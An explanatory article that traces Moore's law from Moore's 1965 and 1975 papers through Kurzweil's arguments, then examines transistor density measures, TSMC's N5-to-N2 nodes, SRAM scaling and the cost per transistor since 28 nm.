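# Transistor density and long-distance bandwidth prices as evidence of exponential progress

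## What the two trends measure and how the argument runs

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of a computer chip. Long-distance bandwidth is the capacity to move data between cities or continents, measured in bits per second. Density has risen since about 1960, and the price of long-distance bandwidth has fallen since at least the late 1980s. Writers on technology often cite the two trends together as evidence that information technology as a whole improves exponentially and will keep doing so.

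Transistor density measures what engineers can build, while bandwidth prices measure what buyers pay. Price is also different from unit cost, which is what a company spends to build a unit of capacity. Density, unit cost and price can move independently. A chipmaker can double density and spend more on each chip, and a carrier can cut its costs on a route without lowering its price because it has no competitors there.

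### Chips and cables

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch in which a voltage on one terminal turns the current between two others on or off. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, which performs a simple computation such as checking whether both of its inputs are on. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors and their wiring, and a large modern one holds many billions of transistors. Manufacturers make all the transistors together by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, and etching and depositing material layer by layer. They then cut the wafer into chips. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Most of a processor consists of logic, which computes, and SRAM, the fast memory beside it. Logic density and SRAM density now improve at different rates, so a single density figure for a whole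 chip depends on how much of each it contains.

Chipmakers call each manufacturing generation a process node. They once named each node after a length that an engineer could measure on the chip, but names such as N3 or "2 nm" now show only the order in which the generations arrive.

An optical fibre is a strand of glass, about as thin as a hair, that guides laser light over long distances. Transmitters can share one fibre by using slightly different colours of light, much as radio stations share the air, and each colour is a separate channel. Operators count long-distance fibres in pairs, one fibre for each direction of traffic.

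A company that wants capacity between two places, say London and New York, can lease one of these channels as a wavelength service, commonly of 100 or 400 gigabits per second. A company that wants to reach the whole internet buys IP transit instead, in which a carrier takes its traffic to and from every other network at a price per megabit per second per month. A wavelength price is for one route, whereas a transit price also covers routers and the carrier's dealings with other networks, so it can fall for reasons unrelated to fibre.

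### What Moore forecast in 1965 and 1975

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the fixed cost of the silicon and its package over more parts, but beyond some number the yield drops enough to raise the cost per component again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at 50 components per chip. Moore expected the optimal number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component.

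The number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for that rate to change much for at least ten years. He therefore expected such a chip to hold about 65,000 components by 1975. Doubling every year from one component in 1959 gives 2⁶ = 64 in 1965 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 in 1975. He drew his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and he recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore 2006) that the last was a device of about sixty components that Fairchild had not yet put on sale.

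Buyers at the time had a reasonable argument against Moore, which was that a chip with many transistors would almost never work. Manufacturers made single transistors at yields of 10 to 20 percent, and if one transistor in five works, eight on the same chip will all work about three times in a million. Moore answered that nothing fundamental kept yields below 100 percent and that engineering effort would raise them. He also calculated that the components would fit. At the tolerances of 1965, a square inch had room for a quarter of a million components (about 390 per square millimetre), so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch without any new way of printing patterns.

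Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, told a conference of engineers that the annual doubling had held, and he divided the growth since 1959 into three factors. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had raised density 32-fold, which together made a 640-fold increase. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning mostly that designers wasted less of the surface. On his figures, density alone rose some 3,200-fold in sixteen years, a doubling every 1.4 years, and bigger chips supplied the rest. He thought designers had nearly exhausted the cleverness, with perhaps another factor of four to come, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

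Historians disagree about how accurate the 1965 forecast was. Mollick (2006), who traced how the law changed over time, calls it quite accurate, while Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, calls it wrong. Moore's data point for 1975 was a 16,384-bit memory chip, which sits near 32,000 components on his own chart, but in his calculations he counted it as about 64,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in complexity over the ten years instead of ten, which agrees with the chart, since 64 × 2⁹ is 32,768. That is growth of 87% a year against a predicted 100%, which is very good for a ten-year forecast of a growth rate.

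The result is weaker for the quantity Moore originally defined. In 1965 he forecast the complexity of the chips with the cheapest components, but by 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips on the market. The chip behind his last point left production within months. His chart also has no points between 1965 and 1968. Mollick found the reason in a later paper, where Moore explained that he left out products from those years because hardly any came close to the limit of complexity.

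In 1975 Moore correctly forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years, but the change came sooner than he expected. He had expected a delay because Intel, the company he had co-founded, was developing larger charge-coupled device memories, the kind he had used as his 1975 example. Stray radiation from their own packaging turned out to make these memories lose data. Intel gave them up, and the doubling time went to two years almost at once. Moore's extrapolation of wafer size in the same talk was less successful. Wafers had been growing about as fast as chips, and he expected them to keep growing. A colleague later pointed out that the trend implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000. In 2006 the industry was using 300-millimetre wafers, about 12 inches across.

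### How the wording drifted

Both forecasts concerned the number of components on a chip. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the 1975 chart in two widely read magazine articles. His caption left out Moore's restriction to "complex integrated circuits". In Mollick's account, this made a line through selected leading-edge products look like a history of chips in general.

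The quoted doubling time also changed. From the 1980s the usual figure was 18 months, which Moore denied ever having given. He traced it to an Intel colleague who had combined the two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Tuomi collected versions in which the number of transistors per square inch, the processing power of a chip, or the power of a whole computer doubles every 18 months, and versions in which the price of computing power halves in that time. Any of these could be true while the others are false. The number of transistors on a chip equals density times area, so it can rise with no change in density. Speed depends on design as well as on transistors, and price depends on competition.

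People still use the term "Moore's law" loosely. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) equates transistor density with the number of transistors on a chip, and Intel's *Press Kit* adds that the doubling every two years comes "with minimal rise in cost". Mollick concludes that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. Moore told Rachel Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, that it was "an observation and a projection" and that people had come to use the name for almost anything that changes exponentially.

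Knowing about the trend also changed it. New process nodes used to arrive about every three years, each with twice the density of the last. Moore recalled that once companies recognised this pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors.

### The arithmetic of exponential change

A quantity changes exponentially when it grows or shrinks by the same percentage every year. If it grows at a rate g (0.41 for 41%), then after t years it is (1 + g)ᵗ times its starting value. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

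doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

A price that falls by a fraction d each year stands at (1 − d)ᵗ of its starting value after t years. Setting that equal to one half gives the halving time:

halving time = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

The time a quantity takes to double or halve is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the absolute value of the natural logarithm of its annual growth factor. Growth of 41% a year is a factor of 1.41, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.344, or two years, which is Moore's 1975 rate. A price that falls 17% a year has a factor of 0.83 and halves in 0.693 / 0.186 = 3.7 years. One that falls 11% a year halves in 0.693 / 0.1165 = 5.9 years, or about six.

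| Change per year | Doubling or halving time | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| +100% | 1 year | 1,024 times the start |
| +59% | 1.5 years | about 100 times |
| +41% | 2 years | 31 times |
| −17% | 3.7 years | 16% of the starting price |
| −11% | 5.9 years | 31% of the starting price |

Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Tuomi calculates that over four decades, a quantity that doubles every year grows 100 million times as much as one that doubles every three years.

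A percentage fall in price produces a larger percentage rise in what a dollar buys. When a price drops 17%, a dollar buys 1/0.83 = 1.20 times as much, a gain of 20%. Published growth rates also need care because they may be continuous rather than annual. Mollick fitted a curve to the density of memory chips and reported an improvement of 31% a year, or a doubling about every 26 months. By the formula above, density growing 31% a year would take 31 months to double. Mollick's two figures roughly agree if the 31% is a continuous rate, the r in eʳᵗ, which compounds to 36% over a year.

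On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten. Exponential change therefore appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a faster rate, which makes rates easy to compare. The scale also makes errors look small. The 1975 chip missed its forecast by a factor of two, but on an axis that covers nearly five tenfold steps, that error takes up less than a third of one step.

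### From two records to a general law

The argument from these records to the future has four steps:

1. Transistor density has grown exponentially.
2. The cost of long-distance bandwidth has fallen exponentially.
3. So information technology as a whole follows exponential trends.
4. So these trends will continue.

The statements about density and bandwidth concern the historical record. Anyone with the data can check whether a constant percentage rate of change fits, once they have settled which density they mean and whether "cost" is the builder's unit cost or the buyer's price. The statement about information technology as a whole is an inference from some cases to a class. Researchers have a related hypothesis that can be tested, the generalised Moore's law, under which a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. The statement about the future is a further inference,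 and it requires a reason to think that whatever produced the past rate will continue.

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil has argued for all four at length, though forecasters had already extrapolated bandwidth in this way in the 1990s. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk in San Francisco, Kurzweil (2005) showed charts of transistor prices, bandwidth and many other trends, from digital storage to genome sequencing, and concluded, "Everything to do with information technology is doubling every 12 to 15 months". Kurzweil (2006) compares the many unpredictable projects that add up to a predictable curve to the molecules of a gas, whose separate paths nobody can predict although the gas as a whole follows precise laws.

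In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expects the curves to continue because of the law he names in the title. His argument starts from feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design better ones. His model has two quantities, the computing power V that a unit of money buys and the accumulated knowledge W of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows each year by an amount proportional to V. It follows that dW/dt = kW for some constant k, so both quantities grow exponentially. He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise over time. As evidence, he reports that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Tuomi disputes the recent doubling times.

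Kurzweil needs more than feedback to answer the objection that every technology meets a limit. He accepts that any single method follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and levelling off as it nears its limit. But he argues that when one method levels off, another takes over, and that this succession keeps overall progress exponential. In computing he counts five methods so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to come next. He sees a similar series of smaller S-curves in communications, driven partly by fibre optics and optical switching.

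Kurzweil's version of the argument is the strongest, because proof that transistors or fibres had reached a limit would count against Moore's law but not against his. He also tracks computing speed per unit of cost rather than transistor density, and any kind of device could supply that speed. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still expects the trend to outlast the transistor, and he calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That figure is a claim about past progress, whereas he infers from the four changes of method in his history of computing that a successor will arrive whenever a technology saturates, and early enough to keep the rate from dropping.

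## Transistor density measured on chips, 1959 to 2026

Engineers quantify transistor density in three ways. They can divide the number of transistors on a finished chip by its area, calculate the smallest space that a manufacturing process allows for one transistor, or use the improvement that a manufacturer announces for a new process node. For one recent pair of nodes, the choice of method changes the estimated doubling time from 2.4 years to 3.3, so it matters when judging whether density grows exponentially.

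### Why the measures disagree

The simplest way to measure density is to divide a chip's transistor count by its area. Apple's A14, a 2020 phone processor, has 11.8 billion transistors in 88 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple A14 Bionic Revealed*, or 134 million per square millimetre. This figure depends on the chip's design as well as the manufacturing process, because chips differ in their mix of logic, SRAM and analogue circuits (which handle continuous signals such as supply voltages), and designers who want speed choose larger logic cells.

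To exclude the effects of chip design, engineers measure the manufacturing process itself. The gate pitch is the distance between the gates, or switching terminals, of neighbouring transistors. The metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires in the tightest layer of wiring. Multiplying the two gives a footprint, an estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. The footprint doesn't account for layout, and engineers can often fit a circuit into less space without making its wires finer.

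Mark Bohr of Intel promoted a formula that does include layout, which Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains and applies. Logic circuits sit in rows of a fixed height H, and their width is a whole number of gate pitches g. A NAND gate, one of the simplest logic circuits, fits 4 transistors into 3 gate pitches. A flip-flop, which stores one bit, fits about 32 into 19. The formula gives the NAND gate a weight of 60% and the flip-flop 40%:

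density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (g × H) ≈ 1.47 / (g × H)

Angstronomics used it on N5, the "5 nm" process of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other firms design. Electron-microscope images of an Apple processor showed a gate pitch of 51 nanometres and a row height of 210 nanometres, which gives 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre. The A14, also an N5 chip, comes within 3% of that. The same process reaches only 92 million with the taller rows that TSMC offers for fast chips.

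TSMC mostly publishes ratios between one node and the next. Its figure for a "mixed" chip assumes 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, as AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* notes. If these percentages are shares of area, and logic becomes 1.6 times as dense while nothing else shrinks, the chip takes up 0.5/1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81 of its old area. A 60% gain in logic density then raises the density of the whole chip by 23%.

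The methods give different results for TSMC's move from N7, which entered production in 2018, to N5, which followed in 2020. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* reports that TSMC claimed 1.8 times the logic density. The footprint method gives 1.6 times, since the gate pitch fell from 57 to 51 nanometres and the metal pitch from 40 to 28. Bohr's formula gives only 1.52, because the rows shrank less than the wires did. N5 fits an extra signal wire into each row, and its method of separating neighbouring circuits needs additional contacts. TSMC based its claim on an Arm processor core laid out in both processes. Such a core can be small and slow or larger and fast, and TSMC chose which versions to compare. Logic density was still doubling every 2.4 years by TSMC's figure, but every 3.3 years by Bohr's formula.

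Intel's announced density gains should be discounted too. Intel had promised that its Intel 4 process would double density, but in *Meteor Lake Die Shot and Architecture Analysis*, Patel (2022) found from photographs of a real chip that the area had fallen by only about 40%, which made it about 1.7 times as dense.

Errors of this kind spread to other density figures. Analysts who multiplied TSMC's claim by the density of N7 calculated a density of about 171 million transistors per square millimetre for N5, which no N5 chip that Angstronomics checked had reached. Some online posts give Apple's M1, another N5 chip, a density of 227 transistors per square millimetre. They omit the word "million", but even 227 million is wrong, because the M1 has 16 billion transistors in about 120 mm², or 133 million per square millimetre.

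### Denser chips and larger chips

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) uses the transistor counts and areas of early Fairchild circuits and later Intel processors to separate growth in density from growth in chip area. It covers 1959 to 2013 and keeps only the densest product of each year. The series ends in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing these figures in 2014.

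They found that the number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, close to Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years, so density grew more slowly than the count, doubling every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. In the later period, the count went through 0.48 doublings a year, of which 0.36 came from higher density and 0.12, or about a quarter, from larger chips. The early doubling time for density matches the 1.4 years that Moore's 1975 figures implied.

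Even with two separate rates, exponential growth fits the density record poorly. Every data point from 1999 onwards lies above the line, whereas the errors of a good fit would fall on both sides. Burg and Ausubel got a better fit by adding two S-curves:

density(t) = K₁ / (1 + e^(−r₁(t − τ₁))) + K₂ / (1 + e^(−r₂(t − τ₂)))

In each term, r is the early growth rate, K is the ceiling and τ is the year in which the curve reaches half the ceiling. The fitted midpoints are 1979 and 2008, and in both stages density took 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Burg and Ausubel compared the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters; lower scores are better. The two-rate exponential scored −26, the two S-curves −40, and a version with six smaller waves −46. In the six-wave version, density rose about tenfold in roughly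 six years, hardly changed for at least three, then rose again.

This is good evidence that Intel's density did not grow by a constant percentage each year, but much weaker evidence that density was about to level off. The later S-curve has a ceiling of 10 million transistors per square millimetre, and the A14 reached 13 times that in 2020. Intel's own figure for the logic of its 10 nm process is 100.8 million. We cannot tell from an S-curve fitted to one burst of growth whether another will follow, and Burg and Ausubel did expect one more, perhaps two, before density saturated. Their method may also exaggerate the steps, because the density of a single company's densest product stays the same until that company's next process arrives.

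### Real chips since 1971

The table divides transistor count by area for eleven well-known chips. The counts come from the makers, as do the areas for the Intel chips and Nvidia's H100. Apple does not publish areas, so those come from people who measured the chips. Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI processor, consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives each die's area as around 800 mm².

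| Year | Chip | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 12 | 190 |
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 29,000 | 33 | 880 |
| 1985 | Intel 386 | 275,000 | 104 | 2,600 |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | 294 | 10,500 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 217 | 194,000 |
| 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo | 291 million | 143 | 2.0 million |
| 2012 | Intel Core i7 (Ivy Bridge) | 1.4 billion | 160 | 8.8 million |
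| 2020 | Apple A14 | 11.8 billion | 88 | 134 million |
| 2020 | Apple M1 | 16 billion | about 120 | 133 million |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 814 | 98 million |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin | 336 billion | about 1,600 | about 210 million |

From the 4004 to Rubin, the transistor count rose 146 million-fold. Density rose about 1.1 million-fold, and the remaining factor of 133 came from greater silicon area. Density doubled 20 times in 55 years, or once every 2.7 years on average, but the pace varied a lot. It doubled about every four years between the 8086 and the Pentium, every 1.7 years between the Pentium and the Core 2 Duo, and every 2.3 years from 2006 to 2020.

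The most recent pace depends on which chips are compared. From the A14 to Rubin, density rose by 57% in six years, a doubling time of more than nine years. From the H100 to Rubin, it slightly more than doubled in four years. The H100, a large, fast chip, packs transistors much less densely than a phone processor made with the same N5 family of processes, so part of the gain from the H100 to Rubin came from Nvidia's design choices. Rubin's area is also uncertain. Chipmakers can print at most 858 mm² in one exposure, and if both of Rubin's dies were that large, its density would be 196 million transistors per mm².

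### Footprints since 1994

Comparing footprints avoids most of these differences between designs. The physicist Richard Jones plotted them for each node since 1994 in Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*. Over the first five nodes, up to 2002, density doubled steadily every 2.2 years (about 26 months). That is faster than the 33-month average Burg and Ausubel found for the whole period after the early 1970s, which again suggests an uneven pace.

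The pace slowed slightly over the next three generations, up to 2009. By then manufacturers could not shrink the flat transistor much further, and in 2012 they moved to the finFET, whose current runs through an upright fin of silicon with the gate wrapped around it. This kept the footprint shrinking for about another decade. The curve flattens markedly at the "2 nm" node, even though chipmakers have changed the transistor again, to thin horizontal sheets of silicon that the gate surrounds completely. They call these nanosheets, and Intel calls its version RibbonFET.

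Soft Machines concludes that Moore's law in its strict sense has ended, because the doubling time keeps getting longer and growth is therefore no longer exponential. The slowdown is clear, but its size is less certain, because the plot uses a Stanford University database up to 2014 and successive editions of an industry roadmap from 2017. A footprint also leaves out gains from layout, which have become more important. According to Angstronomics, gate pitch is now barely shrinking, and most of the remaining gains in density come from reducing the height of the rows, for example by using fewer fins per transistor.

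### From N5 to N2

TSMC's recent nodes show how much of the slowdown affects logic. TSMC dates volume production of N5 to 2020, N3 to 2022 and N2 to the last quarter of 2025. N3 came in two main versions. The original entered production in late 2022, and the cheaper, slightly less dense N3E followed about a year later.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* reports that density for a mixed design rose by about 30% from N5 to N3. From N3E to N2 it rose by 15%, and by up to 20% for logic alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. At a rate of 15% in three years, density doubles in about 15 years, and at 20% it doubles in about 11.

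Those doubling times overstate the slowdown in two ways. First, the mixed figures include SRAM and analogue circuits, which hardly shrank. For logic alone, TSMC gives N3E about 1.6 times the density of N5, and Angstronomics puts it at 1.56. Second, Scotten Jones (2025), a semiconductor analyst, points out in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC appears to compare N2 with N3E, not the original N3. N3E entered production in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, so the 15% gain took about two years. The table shows both ways of counting, with N5 starting in mid-2020.

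| Step | Years | Mixed gain | Mixed doubling time | Logic gain | Logic doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | 3.5 | 30% | 9 years | 60% | 5 years |
| N3E to N2 | 2 | 15% | 10 years | 20% | 8 years |
| Original N3 to N2 | 3 | 15% at most | 15 years or more | 20% at most | 11 years or more |
| N5 to N2 | 5.5 | 50% | 9.5 years | 92% | 6 years |

The last row is the most informative because its result does not depend on which version of N3 is used as the intermediate step. Over the five and a half years it covers, logic density nearly doubled, while the density of a mixed chip rose only half as much. The growth in logic density is still substantial, but it is much slower than in the 1990s, when the doubling time was 2.2 years, and slower than from N7 to N5, when it was 3.3 years.

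Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, sees no such decline. He told Tom's Hardware that transistor density rises about 20% per generation and that TSMC's current rates of improvement are consistent with earlier generations. But the company's older claims imply larger density gains in the past. TSMC still advertises N7 as having three times the logic density of N16, its main process of the mid-2010s. Even over two generations, gains of 20% each would have increased density only 1.44 times.

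Chips that are mostly logic can exceed the mixed figure. Rubin uses N3P, a refinement of N3E, and has about 62% more transistors than its predecessor Blackwell, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Like Rubin, Blackwell had two dies of nearly the maximum size, but it used a process derived from N5, so most of the increase must have come from density. The increase is close to TSMC's logic figure and twice the mixed one.

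N2's density is harder to check than that of its predecessors. Scotten Jones complains that TSMC's technical paper on N2 gave no pitches, so nobody could put them into Bohr's formula. He estimates from TSMC's stated gain and his firm's measurements of N3E that N2 has the densest logic of the processes sold as 2 nm, ahead of Intel's 18A and Samsung's. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* explains that the three companies use different gate and metal pitches. Apple announced its first 2 nm iPhone processor, the A20 Pro, on 9 September 2026, according to Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* (2026).

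### Why SRAM nearly stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores one bit and usually has six transistors. TSMC's densest cell took up 0.027 µm² (square micrometres) on N7 and 0.021 on N5. On the original N3 it shrank by only 5%, to 0.0199 µm², and on N3E it went back to 0.021. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), which reported these N3 figures from an engineering conference, called the end of the old pace "catastrophic" for memory, given that logic was still shrinking well. Intel's cells used to shrink to 50–60% of their former area with each node, but on Intel 4 they shrank only to 70–80%.

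This is partly because much of N3's gain in logic density came from layout. For instance, TSMC let designers alternate taller and shorter rows so that each transistor had no more fins than it needed. An SRAM cell is already a very compact, repetitive pattern, and Angstronomics notes that such methods do not help it. It shrinks only if the pitches do. James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that the original N3 cut the gate pitch by 6 nanometres. But to save money, TSMC then printed some layers of N3E with a single exposure instead of several, which lost part of the density gain.

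FinFETs also limit how small an SRAM cell can be. Designers can make a finFET stronger only by adding whole fins, and the densest cells already use one fin per transistor, so there is none left to remove. The cell's six transistors also need the right balance of strengths to hold a bit during a read and still let it change during a write, and whole fins leave designers few ways to adjust that balance. LaPedus (2025) explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that nanosheets and ribbons can have any width, which makes a small cell easier to design.

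When SRAM does not shrink with the rest of a chip, it takes up a growing share of the area. WikiChip Fuse calculated the effect on a hypothetical processor with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. Moving it from N5 to N3 reduces its area from 56 to 44 mm², while the SRAM stays at 12.6 mm² and its share rises from 22.5% to nearly 30%. The whole chip becomes 27% denser, close to TSMC's figure for a mixed design. Some companies have moved memory off the main chip. In 2022 AMD began bonding a separate piece of SRAM on top of its processors, which adds memory without making the processor larger.

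N2 recovered some density by filling more of the memory array with cells, which still measure 0.021 µm² each. If cells of that size covered the silicon completely, a square millimetre would hold 47.6 million bits. Real arrays hold fewer because they also need circuits to read and write the cells. N5 held 32 megabits per square millimetre, according to Dave Lammers of Semiconductor Digest, so the cells filled about 67% of the area. N2 holds 38.1 megabits, so they fill 80%.

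TSMC achieved this with longer bitlines, the shared wires that carry data in and out of a column of cells. Idle cells leak a little current onto the wire, which limits how many cells can share it. Nanosheets have a higher ratio of on-current to off-current than finFETs, so TSMC could raise the limit from 256 cells to 512 and needed fewer supporting circuits for the same amount of memory. Before TSMC published the cell size, Tom's Hardware had listed it as 0.0175 µm², which is roughly what the higher density would imply if the supporting circuits still took up a third of the area.

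On 18A, Intel's first production process with RibbonFETs, the densest SRAM cell measures 0.021 µm², 0.88 times the area of the finFET version. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports that both Intel's and TSMC's arrays reach 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, an improvement of 23% for Intel and 12% for TSMC. Much of Intel's gain was catching up, since TSMC had made 0.021 µm² cells since 2020. TSMC's SRAM density rose by 19% between N5 and N2, and at that pace it would take about 22 years to double.

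## What a transistor costs

Chip designers usually buy manufacturing by the wafer from a contract manufacturer, or foundry, such as TSMC. Higher density makes transistors cheaper only if the number of working transistors on a wafer grows faster than the wafer's price:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (good chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

The wafer price includes the foundry's profit, so the formula gives the designer's cost, not the foundry's.

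### The break-even point

Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 600 good chips with 15 billion transistors each. A billion transistors then cost $2.22. A new process raises density by 15%, so a chip of the same size holds 17.25 billion. If the new wafer costs $25,000, a billion transistors cost $2.42, which is 9% more. The break-even wafer price is $23,000, 15% above the old price.

That assumes the same yield. If the new process gives only 550 good chips per wafer, the wafer price can rise by 5% before each transistor costs more, because 1.15 × 550/600 = 1.05.

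Yield depends heavily on chip size. If defects land at random, the share of chips that have no defects is roughly e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of 100 mm² chips work but only 20% of 800 mm² chips do. Halving the defect rate, as engineers may do while a process matures, raises those yields to 90% and 45%. The small chip then becomes 10% cheaper and the large one costs less than half as much, with no change in density or wafer price. Two analysts can therefore disagree about a node because one has priced a phone chip on a mature process and the other a large AI chip on a new one.

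The formula also leaves out fixed costs, such as design and masks (the patterned plates that shape the light). Scotten Jones (2020), in *Economics in the 3D Era*, put a set of masks at $1.2 million for a 28 nm chip and $10.5 million for a 7 nm chip. The 7 nm set adds $105 to the cost of each wafer if it is used for 100,000 wafers, but $105,000 if it is used for only 100. The same node can therefore lower the cost per transistor for a company that makes many chips, such as Apple, and raise it for a company with few customers.

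### The long fall

Kressel, in the OECD essay *The end of Moore's Law?*, writes that a single transistor sold for $1.00 in 1960 and that a chip with a billion of them cost less than $3 some sixty years later. The price per transistor therefore halved about every two years, though the 1960 price also included a separate package for the one transistor. In *Moore's Law*, Holt (2016), then head of manufacturing at Intel, compared processors with each other and reported that the price per transistor fell 60,000-fold between the 4004 of 1971 and Intel's 14 nm chips, a halving every 2.8 years. Transistor density rose 46,000-fold from the 4004 to the Ivy Bridge processor of 2012, so the price per square millimetre of Intel processor cannot have changed much.

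Foundry customers had a similar experience. The price of a wafer more than doubled between the 130 nm and 90 nm nodes, but foundries had also moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. The price per unit of area therefore stayed about the same, according to EEJournal (2018), which published these figures from the research firm IC Insights. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives estimates of $2,000 for a TSMC wafer on 90 nm in 2004 and $3,000 for one on 28 nm in 2014.

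After 28 nm, wafer prices rose much faster. HWCooling's series gives $6,000 for 10 nm in 2016, $10,000 for 7 nm in 2018 and $16,000 for 5 nm in 2020, though wafers stayed the same size. Manufacturers now had to print the finest layers in several exposures, and finFETs added further steps. Part of the increase was profit, since Scotten Jones's mask figures imply that a 7 nm wafer cost about $6,000 to make, well below the estimated price.

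### Did the fall stop at 28 nm?

The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) began to question whether smaller transistors would cost less around 2011. *Is the cost reduction associated with IC scaling over?* (Or-Bach, 2012) includes an IBS chart from about that time in which the 20 nm node might cost more per transistor than the previous node. In *FinFETs Not the Best Silicon Road* (2014), IBS's founder, Handel Jones, stated that both 20 nm and 16/14 nm would cost more per gate than 28 nm.

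Handel Jones expected the cost per gate to rise because design software would leave some of the space for gates unused, and because more chips would leak too much current to sell. His wafer costs alone do not lead to that conclusion. Semiconductor Digest's *High cost per wafer, long design cycles may delay 20nm and beyond* (2014) gives them as $2,600 at 28 nm, $3,200 at 20 nm and $4,000 at 16/14 nm, an increase of 54% over two nodes. By 2016 his argument rested mainly on yield. According to a passage that witeken posted to a hardware forum in *Handel Jones*, he conceded that density was growing faster than wafer cost, and that the cost per gate could fall if yield per unit of area held steady, but he believed that yield would not hold steady.

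According to other sources, too, the cost of a transistor stopped falling at 28 nm. Or-Bach quotes Milind Shah of Google, who told engineers at a 2023 conference that transistor cost had stayed flat in each generation since 28 nm. *Cost of transistors*, which plots figures from the chip company Marvell's 2020 investor day, shows that the cost of 100 million gates fell steeply until 28 nm and did not fall after that.

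Intel disagreed. Holt acknowledged that the cost per unit of area was rising faster than before, but said that unusually large gains in density had made up for it at 14 nm. An independent cost model described on SemiWiki closely matched Intel's. In that model, the cost per transistor stopped falling between 20 nm and 16 nm, because foundries introduced finFETs without shrinking the rest of the circuit, and then resumed falling at the historical rate.

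Both camps had a stake in the answer, since Intel was addressing investors and customers, and Handel Jones (2016), in *FD SOI Benefits Rise at 14nm*, was urging companies to adopt a rival to finFETs. But much of the disagreement comes from what the models include. Scotten Jones's 2020 estimates of cost per transistor leave out yield, which Handel Jones expected to cancel the gain. They also assume 185 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's N5, whereas Angstronomics later calculated 138 million from measurements. Correcting the density alone makes an N5 transistor 35% more expensive than in the model.

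Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* reports estimates by the analyst Ben Bajarin that the silicon in Apple's phone processors rose from $0.07 per square millimetre for the 28 nm A7 to $0.25 for the 3 nm A18 Pro. The number of transistors rose from 1 billion to about 20 billion, while the chips stayed near 100 mm². The cost of a billion transistors therefore fell from about $7 to $1.25 in eleven years, before allowing for yield. It halved every four and a half years, which is much slower than before but still a clear decline. Bajarin puts the price of a 28 nm wafer at $5,000, and with IBS's figure of $2,600 the cost would have fallen only about threefold.

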